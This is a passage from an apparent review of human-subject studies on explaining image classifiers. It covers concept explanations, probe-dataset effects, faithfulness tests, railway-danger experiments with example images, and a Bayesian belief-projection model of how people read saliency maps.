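Running the network backwards from the new features produced an altered image. Each row of five images showed one animal turning from a Peeky into a Stretchy.

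The concepts came from an adapted version of Zhang and colleagues' method. Each row showed five images with highlighted regions. All three displays contained 50 images.

The researchers recruited 240 people with academic degrees, 80 for each display. Participants watched instruction videos and passed comprehension tests before the task. The researchers later excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding. The table shows the results for the remaining 192.

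| Attribute | Known relevance | Sorted grid, correct (%) | Counterfactual images, correct (%) | Concepts, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

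The people who saw concepts scored lower than they would have by guessing (50 percent) or by answering "relevant" every time (60 percent). They called attributes relevant about half the time, so they were not simply inclined towards one answer, but they chose the wrong attributes. They most often called background relevant (81 percent), followed by posture (68 percent), while only 32 percent called colour or shape relevant.

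The exclusions can't explain the gap between the concept group and the grid group. The study excluded 21 people from the concept group and nine from the grid group. Even if all 21 had answered every question correctly, the concept group's average would have been only 50 percent.

Counterfactual images were not significantly better than the grid overall (p = 0.44). They helped people recognise that the legs and the colour were relevant, but also made people more likely to call the background relevant. Sixt and colleagues had not planned these comparisons of single attributes, though they corrected for multiple tests.

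### The reasons people gave

The written answers explain the problem with the background. Of the people who saw counterfactual images, 29 noticed no change in the background and called the background irrelevant. Another 21 noticed a slight change, and 12 of them took it as a sign of relevance. The background did change, by an average of 0.045 along each row, according to a second network trained to measure the attributes.

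In the same measurements, block shape changed by 0.62 along a row, almost as much as leg position at 0.66, although changing the legs flipped ten times as many predictions. A viewer who judged relevance by the amount of visible change would have thought the two about equally important, a mistake that couldn't be detected from answers to the yes-or-no questions.

Many people who saw the grid reasoned from its certainty columns, which usually helped, but 14 people were confused when an animal with clearly visible legs appeared under "unsure". With all three displays, some participants expected every image to support a hypothesis. One ruled out colour as relevant because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while people who thought in terms of "more likely to be blue" handled exceptions better.

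People typically had difficulty with the highlighting in concept explanations. Across the study, 38 people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently. One wrote that the system should have marked only the legs and the adjoining part of the spine, whereas "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another noticed rows in which the animal was highlighted but not the background, and correctly concluded from this ambiguous display that the reason could be colour, shape or rotation.

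That second answer also makes the group's judgement of the background puzzling. Sixt and colleagues do not explain the reversed answers, but two possible mistakes would push accuracy below chance. The highlights came from a coarse eight-by-eight grid, so they may have extended past the edges of the animals and made the background seem relevant. And if one row highlighted both red and blue animals, a person looking for consistency would have ruled out colour.

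### Why the concepts did so badly

The factorisation itself may have been weak. The invertible network has negative activations, so Sixt and colleagues had to allow negative numbers in $S$ and $P$. Excluding negative numbers seems to make concepts easier for people to recognise. Zhang and colleagues had used several methods to find concepts and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to match a highlighted region to one of five concept rows. With ResNet50 and ImageNet photographs, people matched 74 percent correctly when the factorisation excluded negative numbers, but only 38 percent with principal component analysis, which allows them. Their average confidence was 78 percent in both cases. Sixt and colleagues' 2022 concepts may therefore have been hard to recognise, whether or not they were relevant.

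The concepts were also only weakly related to the classifier's output. The researchers took ten concepts from layer 342 of 641 and kept the five that correlated best with the class score, but those correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34. Each concept alone therefore accounted for 4 to 12 percent of the variation in the score, so a person who understood one perfectly would still learn little about the classifier's decisions.

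The concept display made this worse by leaving out the classifier's output, so the concept group had to judge relevance without seeing it. The grid arranged the images by class score, so a person could look for what changed from left to right, but the concept rows had no such order. Sixt and colleagues reasonably avoided labelling the concepts "more Peeky" or "more Stretchy" because the correlations were so weak that a row with one label would have contained both animals.

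The last reason is probably the most important. Overlapping features can explain why people failed to separate colour from shape, but not why fewer than half recognised the relevance of the legs, which is easy to see in a sorted grid. However, the study varied the method, the display and the strength of the concepts together, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Sorting each concept's images by class score would test the display, and choosing concepts with stronger correlations would test the factorisation. The results are strong evidence against this way of presenting concepts, but weaker evidence against concept explanations in general.

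### The same model, different concepts

Other methods use concepts that people have already labelled. They run the classifier on a probe dataset, a collection of images with labels such as "chair" or "dog", and look for the concepts that tend to occur with each output. Viewers don't have to guess what a concept means, but how relevant it appears can depend on the probe dataset.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2023) explained one ResNet18 scene classifier with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. The main concepts for a hockey arena were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal. "Dog" was also important for cornfields in the Pascal explanation but not in the ADE20k one. Dogs appear in 12 percent of Pascal images and 0.5 percent of ADE20k images.

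The classifier was the same in both cases, so a reader who took "dog" as a fact about how it recognises cornfields would be misled by the choice of probe dataset. The explanation describes which labels go with the output in a particular set of photographs. The method is also limited to labelled concepts, so if nobody has labelled ice rinks, it has to pick something else that tends to appear in the same images.

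Concept vectors also differed between the two datasets. For 32 concepts that a linear classifier could recognise fairly well in both, the average cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors was below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A layer with hundreds of feature maps may have many directions that separate images with ceilings from images without them about equally well, so low similarity does not prove that the vectors represent different things. It is still a good reason to compute a TCAV score with several probe datasets.

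Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were meant to explain. For example, bathrooms were easier to recognise from a network's features than toilets, showers or bathtubs were. They argue that a classifier is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs if it has trouble recognising bathtubs. This difficulty is a fair warning sign, but a classifier could still combine several unreliable clues into a reliable answer.

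### How many concepts people can use

In one user study, 125 Mechanical Turk workers saw photographs with an explanation for each of four scene classes. Each explanation was a weighted sum of concepts. Participants ticked the concepts they could see, and the software added up the class scores. Another group saw ten example images for each class instead.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised (%) | Correct predictions of the output (%) | Median time per image (seconds) |
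|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 64.8 | 17.4 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 63.2 | 27.5 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 63.6 | 46.2 |
| Example images | – | 60.0 | 11.6 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts. They base this limit on how well people recognized concepts, how long they took and what they preferred. Explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts were preferred by 82 percent of people. Accuracy in predicting the output hardly changed between 8 and 32 concepts.

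The predictions are also weak evidence of whether participants understood the classifier. In the concept groups, participants only had to spot objects. Software then found the class with the highest total, and the researchers counted that as the participant's prediction. They had chosen photographs for which a perfect list of concepts would always give the classifier's answer, so all the errors came from overlooking concepts or ticking absent ones. Even with this help, participants did little better than those who saw example images.

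### Concepts that do not account for the output

People could also read a concept explanation correctly and still be misled because it is unfaithful. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, test whether the concepts and their stated importances are enough to reproduce the classifier's scores. For a network that averages the last layer into a single list of activations $h$, they calculate

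$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{ik} \, p_{ik}(h)$$

where $p_{ik}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the image and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance. They compare $\hat{y}_i$ with the real score of every class. The weighted sum is deliberately simple because it stands for the calculation a reader would have to do.

Earlier measures could miss serious faults in an explanation. Zhang and colleagues' measure rebuilds the activations from the concepts and passes them through the original network, but it doesn't use the concepts' importances. When Kumar and Ahuja replaced the importances with random numbers, the explanation still got a perfect score. Even a careful reader of that explanation would have been wrong about which concepts mattered.

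They then tested seven methods of automatic discovery on a ResNet-50 that recognises objects, with five concepts per class, and found none of them faithful. The best was a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents activations using a few concepts from a larger set. The weighted sum of its concepts gave the same top class as the classifier 99.2 percent of the time, but on average it put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes. Comparing only the top classes can miss such errors. If a classifier gives "husky" a probability of 0.9 and "wolf" 0.1, while the explanation implies 0.6 and 0.4, "husky" comes first in both, but the explanation makes the decision look much closer than it was.

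This is a demanding test. Most of the methods find concepts for one class at a time, and Kumar and Ahuja partly attribute the errors to applying those concepts to images of other classes. The errors may not matter to someone who only wants a rough account of what huskies have in common, but they do matter for class evidence, because evidence for a husky depends on the scores of competing classes. The test covers only the last layer, so it can't be applied to the concepts that Sixt and colleagues took from the middle of their network.

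One remedy is to build the concepts into the classifier. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) does this for convolutional networks and vision transformers, so that the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the class score. In one example, the concept "yellow" contributes 4.3 percent of the score for "school bus". That share is accurate, but the weights in the sum depend on the image, so repainting the bus could change the other contributions as well, and the score might not fall by 4.3 percent.

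### Recognising a concept and knowing its relevance

Many user studies of concepts test only whether people can recognise them. In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) showed 58 people photographs, each with one highlighted region, and asked which of five rows of examples showed the same concept. People could choose up to three rows or none. They matched 72.1 percent correctly with ConEx, 58.5 percent with ACE and 34.3 percent with MCD, which represents each concept by several directions in the activations instead of one.

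Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues had used the same task with 41 people in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025). Their method, HU-MCD, finds concepts among segments that a separate image model cuts out. People matched correctly 70.2 percent of the time with HU-MCD, 42.9 percent with ACE and 31.2 percent with MCD.

A person can do the matching task without knowing anything about the classifier. If the highlighted region is a dog's ear and one row shows ears, that row is the obvious answer, whether ears raise the class score, lower it or have no effect. Grobrügge and colleagues' method calculates a concept's activation (how strongly it is present) separately from its relevance (how much it contributes to the class score), but the task tests only whether people recognise what is present.

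Recognisability and faithfulness can also diverge. The table combines the matching results with Kumar and Ahuja's measurements. All the results come from a ResNet50, but with different photographs, so small differences between them mean little.

| Method | Correct matches by people (%) | Same top class as the classifier (%) | Share of probability on wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative factorisation | 74.4 | 98.9 | 0.63 |
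| MCD | 31.2 and 34.3 | 99.4 | 0.43 |
| HU-MCD | 70.2 | 99.7 | 0.38 |

People recognised concepts from non-negative factorisation more than twice as often as those from MCD, although MCD's concepts accounted better for the classifier's output. HU-MCD did well on recognition and best of the three on faithfulness, so a method can do well on both. But people's success in the matching task is not evidence that a concept matters to the classifier.

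ConEx's concepts begin as words. A language model suggests attributes for a class, such as "floppy ears", and a segmentation model searches photographs for them. ConEx keeps an attribute if it appears in enough images of the class and meets a threshold for how much of the object it covers. Neither condition involves the classifier under study. People may recognise the concepts easily because they started as human descriptions.

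ConEx does calculate relevance afterwards, partly by blacking out the region and measuring the drop in the class probability. For a hornbill with a yellow beak, Elisha and colleagues suggest that this reveals which attribute drove the prediction. But blacking out the beak removes both its colour and its shape, so you can't tell from the drop which of them mattered. The label "yellow beak" would still lead a reader to credit the colour.

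## Judging a model by example images of its concepts

Some concept explanations consist only of concept images. The explanation for a photograph labelled "dangerous", for example, is a row of other photographs. Viewers have to work out which things in those photographs the classifier responded to, and then decide whether it should have. In two experiments with railway scenes, people rated a simulated classifier higher when features that matter for danger stayed the same across the row, but they didn't rate it lower when an irrelevant background also stayed the same.

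### What repeats and what varies

Suppose the classified photograph shows a man walking on railway tracks near a red signal box. If the classifier uses his distance from the tracks, photographs of people far from any track will activate it differently and won't appear in the row of example images. If it ignores the signal box, the box will appear in the row only about as often as it does in the whole collection. So the classifier retained the features that repeat across the row and ignored those that vary. If all five pictures contain a signal box, the classifier may have learned to recognise a particular station, and it could then miss a person on the tracks elsewhere.

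The strength of the warning depends on how common the feature is. If a share $p$ of the photographs show the signal box and the classifier ignores it, the chance that all five pictures show it anyway is

$$P(\text{all five match}) = p^5$$

This is 1 in 100,000 if a tenth of the photographs show the signal box, 1 in 32 if half of them do, and 59 percent if nine tenths do. Someone who sees only the row doesn't know $p$. The relevant $p$ is how common the box is among photographs that share the features the classifier does use. If nearly all the photographs of people on tracks come from one station, its signal box will appear repeatedly in the row even though the classifier responds only to people on tracks. The row would still correctly show which photographs activate the classifier, but a viewer who concluded that the classifier responds to the signal box would be misreading it.

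When the example images have several things in common, a heatmap on each image can help narrow down which one the feature responds to. In one ResNet-50 example from Singla and Feizi's *Salient ImageNet* (2021), the ground, the water and the sky were all candidates, and the heatmaps marked the ground. In another, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires. They then altered the photograph to activate the feature more strongly, and the result suggested that the feature responded to the wires.

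The pictures in a row are also a small and extreme sample, because they usually come from the top of a ranking. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) warns that two concepts can share the same top images even if their strengths in the other images are uncorrelated.

The top-ranked examples also depend on the collection they come from. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a neuron in a language model that seemed to stand for one simple idea. The sentences that activated it most suggested a different idea when they came from Wikipedia, and a third when they came from books. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the labels given to single units of an image network likewise depended on the probe dataset. The best label for one unit was "bathtub" with ADE20k and "cat" with Pascal, though neither fitted well.

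### Finding the common feature

People can often find what a set of pictures has in common. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with feature maps from the convolutional network Inception V1. Participants saw photographs that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Ten people chose correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a second experiment with 23 people, laypeople did as well as experts. Accuracy was 73 percent when participants were shown only one strongly activating photograph before choosing.

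The task was easier than interpreting a real explanation, because one of the two new photographs came from the top of the ranking and the other from the bottom. People could also choose correctly by ruling out the new photograph that resembled the weakly activating examples. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated a later version of the task but replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the feature. People still chose correctly 60.0 percent of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for a vision transformer.

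Identifying which part of a picture causes the activation is harder. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They showed people two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked which copy would activate an Inception V1 unit more. People who saw no examples were right 60 percent of the time, probably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Seeing examples of various kinds, including ordinary photographs, raised this only to 66 or 67 percent. Features occur together in ordinary photographs, as dogs' eyes do with dogs' faces, which makes it hard to tell which one activates the unit.

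Colin and colleagues removed the answer options. They showed people nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps, plus a synthetic image of the feature, and asked them to click where it would appear in a new photograph. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical score ranged from 71 to 86 across six vision transformers, so people usually clicked in a sensible place. Other participants described each feature in words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a widely used pretrained model, with an average rating of 3.68. Yet DINOv2 had the lowest clicking score, and people's descriptions of its features agreed least. Example images can evidently give people a strong but mistaken impression of what the images have in common.

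In all these experiments, people had to find the common feature but did not have to judge it. An engineer who reviews a classifier also has to decide whether a repeated feature is a good sign.

### Five kinds of match

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) studied how people judge a model by example images of its concepts. Müller, who also wrote the 2024 review of saliency map studies, showed 33 people photographs of pedestrians near railway tracks, each supposedly labelled "dangerous" or "not dangerous" by a classifier. The classifier was simulated, and Müller assembled the concept images by hand to control what repeated across them.

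In each of 60 trials, participants first said whether the classifier's decision was correct. They then saw the photograph with a heatmap over the person, next to five smaller pictures of what the AI had supposedly seen there. They rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job, named the concept in a few words, and explained their rating. The table shows the example pictures for one photograph, of someone walking on the tracks, and the mean ratings across all photographs.

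| Kind of concept images | What the five pictures showed | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise match | People walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalisation | People on the tracks doing various things | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | People standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | People walking on, beside, across or away from the tracks | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in similar clothes, with no tracks | 31.9 |

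All the differences were significant except the one between generalisations and wrong actions. Müller had expected people to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches, and higher than wrong actions. On this view, a classifier that groups everyone on the tracks together has learned to recognise the danger, whatever they are doing there.

But participants weren't clearly wrong to rate the generalisations lower. A person who is walking may be about to step off the tracks, so the action is somewhat relevant to danger. The similar rating for wrong actions doesn't prove that people missed the difference, either. Everyone in both rows is on the tracks, and a participant might reasonably think that this is all the classifier needs. Some of the generalisations also varied something other than the action, such as why a person couldn't see the train.

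Whether people agreed with the decision had a larger effect than most of the differences between rows. When they agreed that a scene was dangerous, they gave precise matches 90.8 and irrelevant pictures, which showed people in similar clothes, 44.3. When they thought the classifier had wrongly called a scene dangerous, they gave precise matches only 40.7, slightly less than they gave irrelevant pictures when they agreed. The overall means weight both situations equally, which is why even precise matches averaged only 62.8.

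### The names people gave the concepts

The labels are better evidence of what people saw in the pictures. Müller excluded two participants who had labelled the classified photograph instead, and counted what the others mentioned in their labels.

| Kind of concept images | Labels with a relation to the tracks (%) | Labels with an action (%) | Labels with a surface feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
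| Precise match | 93.8 | 55.6 | 0.3 |
| Generalisation | 93.8 | 36.8 | 0.0 |
| Wrong action | 96.4 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong relation | 87.1 | 37.1 | 0.3 |
| Irrelevant | 12.1 | 30.9 | 41.9 |
| All | 76.7 | 39.1 | 8.6 |

Participants mentioned the action as often for five people doing different things as for five people standing on the tracks. If they had named whatever repeated, they would have mentioned it much more often for the people on the tracks. In the irrelevant pictures, only a surface feature such as a red garment or an umbrella systematically repeated, and fewer than half of the labels included it. Some participants just wrote "person" or "man".

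People therefore seem to have named what they considered important for danger, not just what the pictures had in common. This would make users less likely to spot a shortcut in a row of pictures, because a shortcut is by definition something that shouldn't matter. But the instructions asked for a word or a short phrase, so a participant who wrote "person on tracks" may well have also noticed that everyone was standing.

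In their explanations, participants mentioned the concept in 87.7 percent of trials and the classifier's decision in 74.4 percent. The most common specific reason was the relation to the tracks (12.9 percent), compared with 4.5 percent for the action. In 7.2 percent of trials, participants commented on how closely the pictures matched the photograph, usually to complain that the match wasn't close enough and never that it was too close. They also mentioned differences among the five pictures (4.2 percent), mostly as a fault, and some objected when the photograph showed a man and the pictures included women or children.

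Many researchers also prefer rows of similar images. Elisha and colleagues, for example, scored the concepts in their ConEx study partly by how closely people's descriptions of each one agreed. Five pictures of the same station would probably score well, although the repetition might reveal that the model relies on a shortcut.

### When the background repeats

*When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) added a repeated background, which none of Müller's rows had contained alongside the relevant features. The 59 participants rated another simulated classifier of railway danger, again with five concept images per photograph. The three relevant features were the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced, and their action. The background was irrelevant, because all the photographs came from one railway testing facility and the backgrounds differed only in appearance.

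Each feature either matched the classified photograph in all five pictures or varied, and the 128 trials covered every combination. An instruction video had warned participants that concept images too similar to the classified photograph raise doubts about whether the AI will recognise other images. A participant who applied this warning would rate the classifier higher when the background varied.

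| Feature | Mean rating when it stayed the same | Mean rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The three differences for the relevant features were highly significant, and the one for the background was not significant (p = 0.10). Participants told relevant features from irrelevant ones, as the inference requires, but didn't penalise the classifier for retaining an irrelevant one. If they had just been rewarding pictures that looked like the photograph, a repeated background should have raised the ratings too, since it fills much of the picture.

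The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the background effect of about −0.3 to 3.1 points. So although the difference was not significant, people may still have had a small preference for the same background. An average preference in the other direction, which the warning should have produced, could be only very slight if it fell within this interval.

Opposite preferences could still have cancelled out in the average. Müller and Klausing checked and found that the two ratings differed by less than five points for 40 of the 59 participants. Fourteen people preferred the same background by at least five points, and only five preferred varied ones by that much. Some of these 19 may have reached a five-point difference by chance, since each person's ratings also depended on many other things.

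A repeated background did raise the ratings in some conditions. People preferred the same background when the distance from the tracks varied (p = 0.01), but the background made no difference when the distance stayed the same. Müller and Klausing found a significant preference for the same background in two of all the combinations. In one, distance was the only relevant feature that varied. In the other, distance and direction both varied and the action stayed the same.

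They conclude that people may even encourage shortcuts, since participants rewarded the classifier for retaining the background when it had failed to retain the distance. The evidence for this is mixed. The preference was not significant for the row that shows a shortcut most clearly, where only the background repeats and all three relevant features vary. An analysis with five factors (the four features, plus whether people agreed with the decision) also tests 31 effects, so one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. The two most complex interactions behind the conclusion had p-values of 0.046 and 0.039. The evidence for a preference when only the action stayed the same was much stronger (p < 0.001), but that result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

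### Rating the AI and naming its features

Participants in both experiments rated how well the AI had done its job but were not asked which features it had used. A participant could have realised that the classifier relied on the background and still rated it highly because its decision was right. Another could have ignored what the classifier represents and judged something easier, such as whether the pictures showed the things that matter for danger. Either way of rating would produce a background effect near zero.

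The design also made the repetition hard to interpret. A feature that varied still matched the photograph in two or three of the five pictures, so participants had to distinguish five matches from two or three. They didn't know how often each background occurred in the collection. They were also rating a single AI that appeared to use the background in half of the trials and ignore it in the rest. Participants who noticed this inconsistency might have attributed the repetition to chance, or formed one opinion of the AI and stopped adjusting it from trial to trial.

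Müller and Klausing point out that a real classifier might retain "rural area" or "sunny weather" instead of one exact scene, and such a similarity is much harder to notice than an identical background. This suggests that people would do even worse in practice. However, the participants were novices. Train drivers use the surroundings to predict danger, and an engineer who has seen a classifier fail at a new site may interpret a repeated background differently.

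People do report irrelevant features when someone asks about them directly. For each of 1,160 pairs of a class and a feature, Singla and Feizi showed five Mechanical Turk workers five photographs that strongly activated the feature, and asked whether the highlighted feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. For 160 pairs, most of the five workers chose a separate object or the background. Their answers weren't always consistent. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) reports that four features for the class "groom" had much the same photographs and heatmaps, but the workers judged three irrelevant to the class and one part of it.

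In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, six computer science students marked irrelevant concepts, with two students reviewing each network. When the concepts were image patches, they agreed on average 97.9 percent of the time for a network that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, and 82.4 percent for one that distinguished cats from dogs. Unlike the railway participants, the students were told to look for shortcuts, and they judged isolated features instead of whole scenes. Either difference could explain why the students objected to irrelevant concepts and the railway participants didn't.

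Asking people directly whether a feature is relevant may expose other errors. In Sixt and colleagues' experiment with computer-generated animals, people who saw concept explanations usually said the background was relevant when it was not.

A direct test of the inference would use two real classifiers of railway danger, one trained on dangerous scenes from a single station and the other on scenes from many. The researchers would measure how much each classifier relies on the background by pasting the same person into different stations and comparing the outputs. Participants would see concept images from one classifier, along with a sample of the whole collection to show how common each background is. They would then answer three separate questions: which features the classifier used, what it would output if the same person stood on the tracks at another station, and whether using the background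 is a fault. A comparison group would answer without seeing concept images.

If people failed to name the background, they would need help reading the pictures, such as a row from the other classifier for comparison. If they named it, predicted the error at the new station and still approved of the classifier, clearer pictures wouldn't help.

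## Why people read explanations this way

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why people misread explanations. People may expect the classifier to reason as they do, they may answer an easier question than the one they face, or they may fill in details that the explanation leaves out. The first idea has the best evidence from image recognition, and it includes a formula that predicts what people will conclude from a particular saliency map.

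### Expecting the classifier to agree

People asked to guess how a classifier will label a photograph of a barn will probably say "barn". Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, use the term "belief projection" for predicting another agent's judgement by assuming that it matches one's own. They showed each participant about 150 photographs, each with two possible labels, and asked which label the convolutional network ResNet-50 had chosen. One of the two labels was always correct. The network had misclassified two thirds of the photographs, and for these the other label was the one it had chosen.

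| | Network's right answers predicted (%) | Network's errors predicted (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (76 people) | 85.3 | 32.5 | 49.8 |
| Saliency maps and example images (66 people) | 78.9 | 44.0 | 55.0 |
| Someone who always expects the correct label | 100 | 0 | 33 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Without explanations, people predicted most of the network's right answers but missed most of its errors, so overall they did no better than guessing.

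A general belief that classifiers are accurate could produce the same numbers, so the effect of familiarity is better evidence for projection. Seven other people had rated each pair of classes for familiarity, meaning whether they could tell the two apart. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole more easily than a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. When a pair was more familiar, participants were better at predicting the network's correct answers and worse at predicting its errors. They evidently expected the network to do well on pairs they could easily tell apart themselves.

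The full experiment had 631 participants and 15 combinations of labels, examples and maps. Overall, saliency maps made people better at predicting the network's errors but worse at predicting its correct answers. Maps also weakened the influence of familiarity. Yang and colleagues suggest that people consider that the network may be wrong when a map highlights something senseless or ambiguous, such as thin metal strips that could belong to an electric fan or a buckle.

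Another possible explanation for the results without maps is that some participants just named the object in the photograph, without thinking about the network. That would also make them good at predicting the network's right answers for familiar classes and bad at predicting its errors.

### Comparing the map with one's own

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned belief projection into a formula. In their theory, a person starts with an expectation about the label and compares the saliency map with the map they would draw to justify each label. They then shift towards the label whose imagined map looks more like the real one. The formula is Bayes' rule:

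$$P(c \mid m, x) = \frac{p(m \mid c, x)\, P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(m \mid c', x)\, P(c' \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $m$ the saliency map and $c$ a label. The prior, $P(c \mid x)$, is the probability the person gives to the label before seeing the map. The likelihood, $p(m \mid c, x)$, expresses how well the map fits that label:

$$p(m \mid c, x) = \lambda \exp\left(-\lambda (1 - s_c)\right)$$

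The similarity $s_c$ between the saliency map and the person's own map $h_c$ for the label is the cosine similarity:

$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i h_{c,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_i m_i^2}\, \sqrt{\sum_i h_{c,i}^2}}$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels. It is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap. The decay rate $\lambda$ controls how strongly a mismatch counts against a label. The exponential form comes from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found in 1987 that people extend what they know about one thing to another less and less readily as the two become less similar.

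Suppose a photograph with the true label "toaster" also shows a quill. The photograph has four regions of equal size, and the saliency map's values are 0.4 for the toaster, 0.7 for the quill, 0.59 for the table and 0 for the wall. A person would mark only the toaster to justify "toaster" and only the quill to justify "quill". The squares of the map's four values add up to almost 1, so the cosine similarity between the map and the person's marking is about 0.4 for "toaster" and 0.7 for "quill".

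With an illustrative decay rate of 5, the exponential is $\exp(-5 \times 0.6) = 0.050$ for "toaster" and $\exp(-5 \times 0.3) = 0.223$ for "quill". The factor $\lambda$ in front cancels out. If the person's prior for "toaster" is 0.73, then

$$P(\text{toaster}) = \frac{0.73 \times 0.050}{0.73 \times 0.050 + 0.27 \times 0.223} \approx 0.38$$

The person began by expecting "toaster" and now thinks "quill" more likely. Other maps would have had different effects:

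| Similarity to the person's "toaster" map | Similarity to the person's "quill" map | Probability of "toaster" after seeing the map |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.73 |

The formula uses only the difference between the two similarities. If the map highlights a watermark that the person would not mark for either label, the formula leaves their expectation at 0.73, because it has no term for surprise. A real person might take such an odd map as a sign that the classifier had made a mistake, as Yang and colleagues suggested in 2021, and switch to "quill".

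### How well the formula predicts people's answers

To test the formula, Yang and colleagues used 89 photographs, of which a ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. As in the earlier study, participants chose between the true label and one other label. One group of 41 people saw no maps, and the researchers used their answers as the prior for each photograph. On average, this group chose the true label 73 percent of the time. Another 46 people saw saliency maps. The researchers made each map by covering the photograph with 1,000 random masks and averaging the masks, giving more weight to those that left the classifier confident in its label.

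Separate groups supplied the human maps. After exclusions, 65 people had outlined the important regions for the true labels and 72 for the rival labels. The researchers averaged the drawings for each label and compared the averages with the saliency maps. They chose the decay rate that best fitted the answers of the people who saw maps.

| Answers that matched the classifier's label (%) | Classifier wrong | Classifier right |
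|---|---|---|
| People without maps | 33 | 86 |
| People with maps | 47 | 83 |
| Formula's prediction for people with maps | 45 | 84 |

Maps raised the share of correct predictions on average but lowered it for 33 of the 89 photographs. The formula reproduced both changes without any information about whether the classifier was right. Across the photographs, the rank correlation between the formula's predictions and people's success was 0.86. The researchers had registered their six main hypotheses but had not planned this correlation analysis.

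Part of this fit comes from the measured prior. Even without maps, people matched the classifier far more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and most of this gap remained when they saw maps. Any prediction that included the gap would therefore correlate strongly with the results, so Yang and colleagues also tested the prior alone, which assumes that maps have no effect. Its mean squared error was 0.014 higher than the full formula's (95 percent confidence interval 0.004 to 0.024). An increase of 0.014 is what would result if predictions that were all off by 10 percentage points were instead off by about 15. Comparing maps therefore explains something the prior can't. But the paper reports no correlation for the prior alone, so the 0.86 doesn't show how much of people's reasoning the comparison accounts for.

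Two other versions help show which parts of the formula matter. When the researchers replaced the exponential with a curve that didn't rise steadily with similarity, the error grew by 0.015, making the formula about as inaccurate as ignoring the maps. Replacing cosine similarity with the total difference between pixels added only 0.005. The experiment is good evidence that people favour the label whose map looks more like the saliency map, but weaker evidence that they judge similarity the way cosine similarity does. Both measures compare maps pixel by pixel, so the experiment doesn't test whether people compare meaningful parts, such as ears.

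The drawings are a further weakness. The researchers asked people to enclose the object for the true labels, but to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to for the rival labels. They also excluded people whose drawings differed too much from the group's, which removed 95 of the 160 people who drew for the true labels. The theory is about the map each person would draw, but the experiment used the average of other people's drawings, so it can't show whether a bird expert and a layperson reach different conclusions from the same map because they expect different highlights.

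### Answering an easier question

When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one instead. Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this substitution in 2002. When someone reads an explanation, the hard question might be whether a feature mattered to the classifier, and the easier one whether it matters to the reader. Müller and Klausing suggest substitution as one possible reason why people in their railway experiment did not object to a repeated background. Participants may have ignored the background because it has nothing to do with danger.

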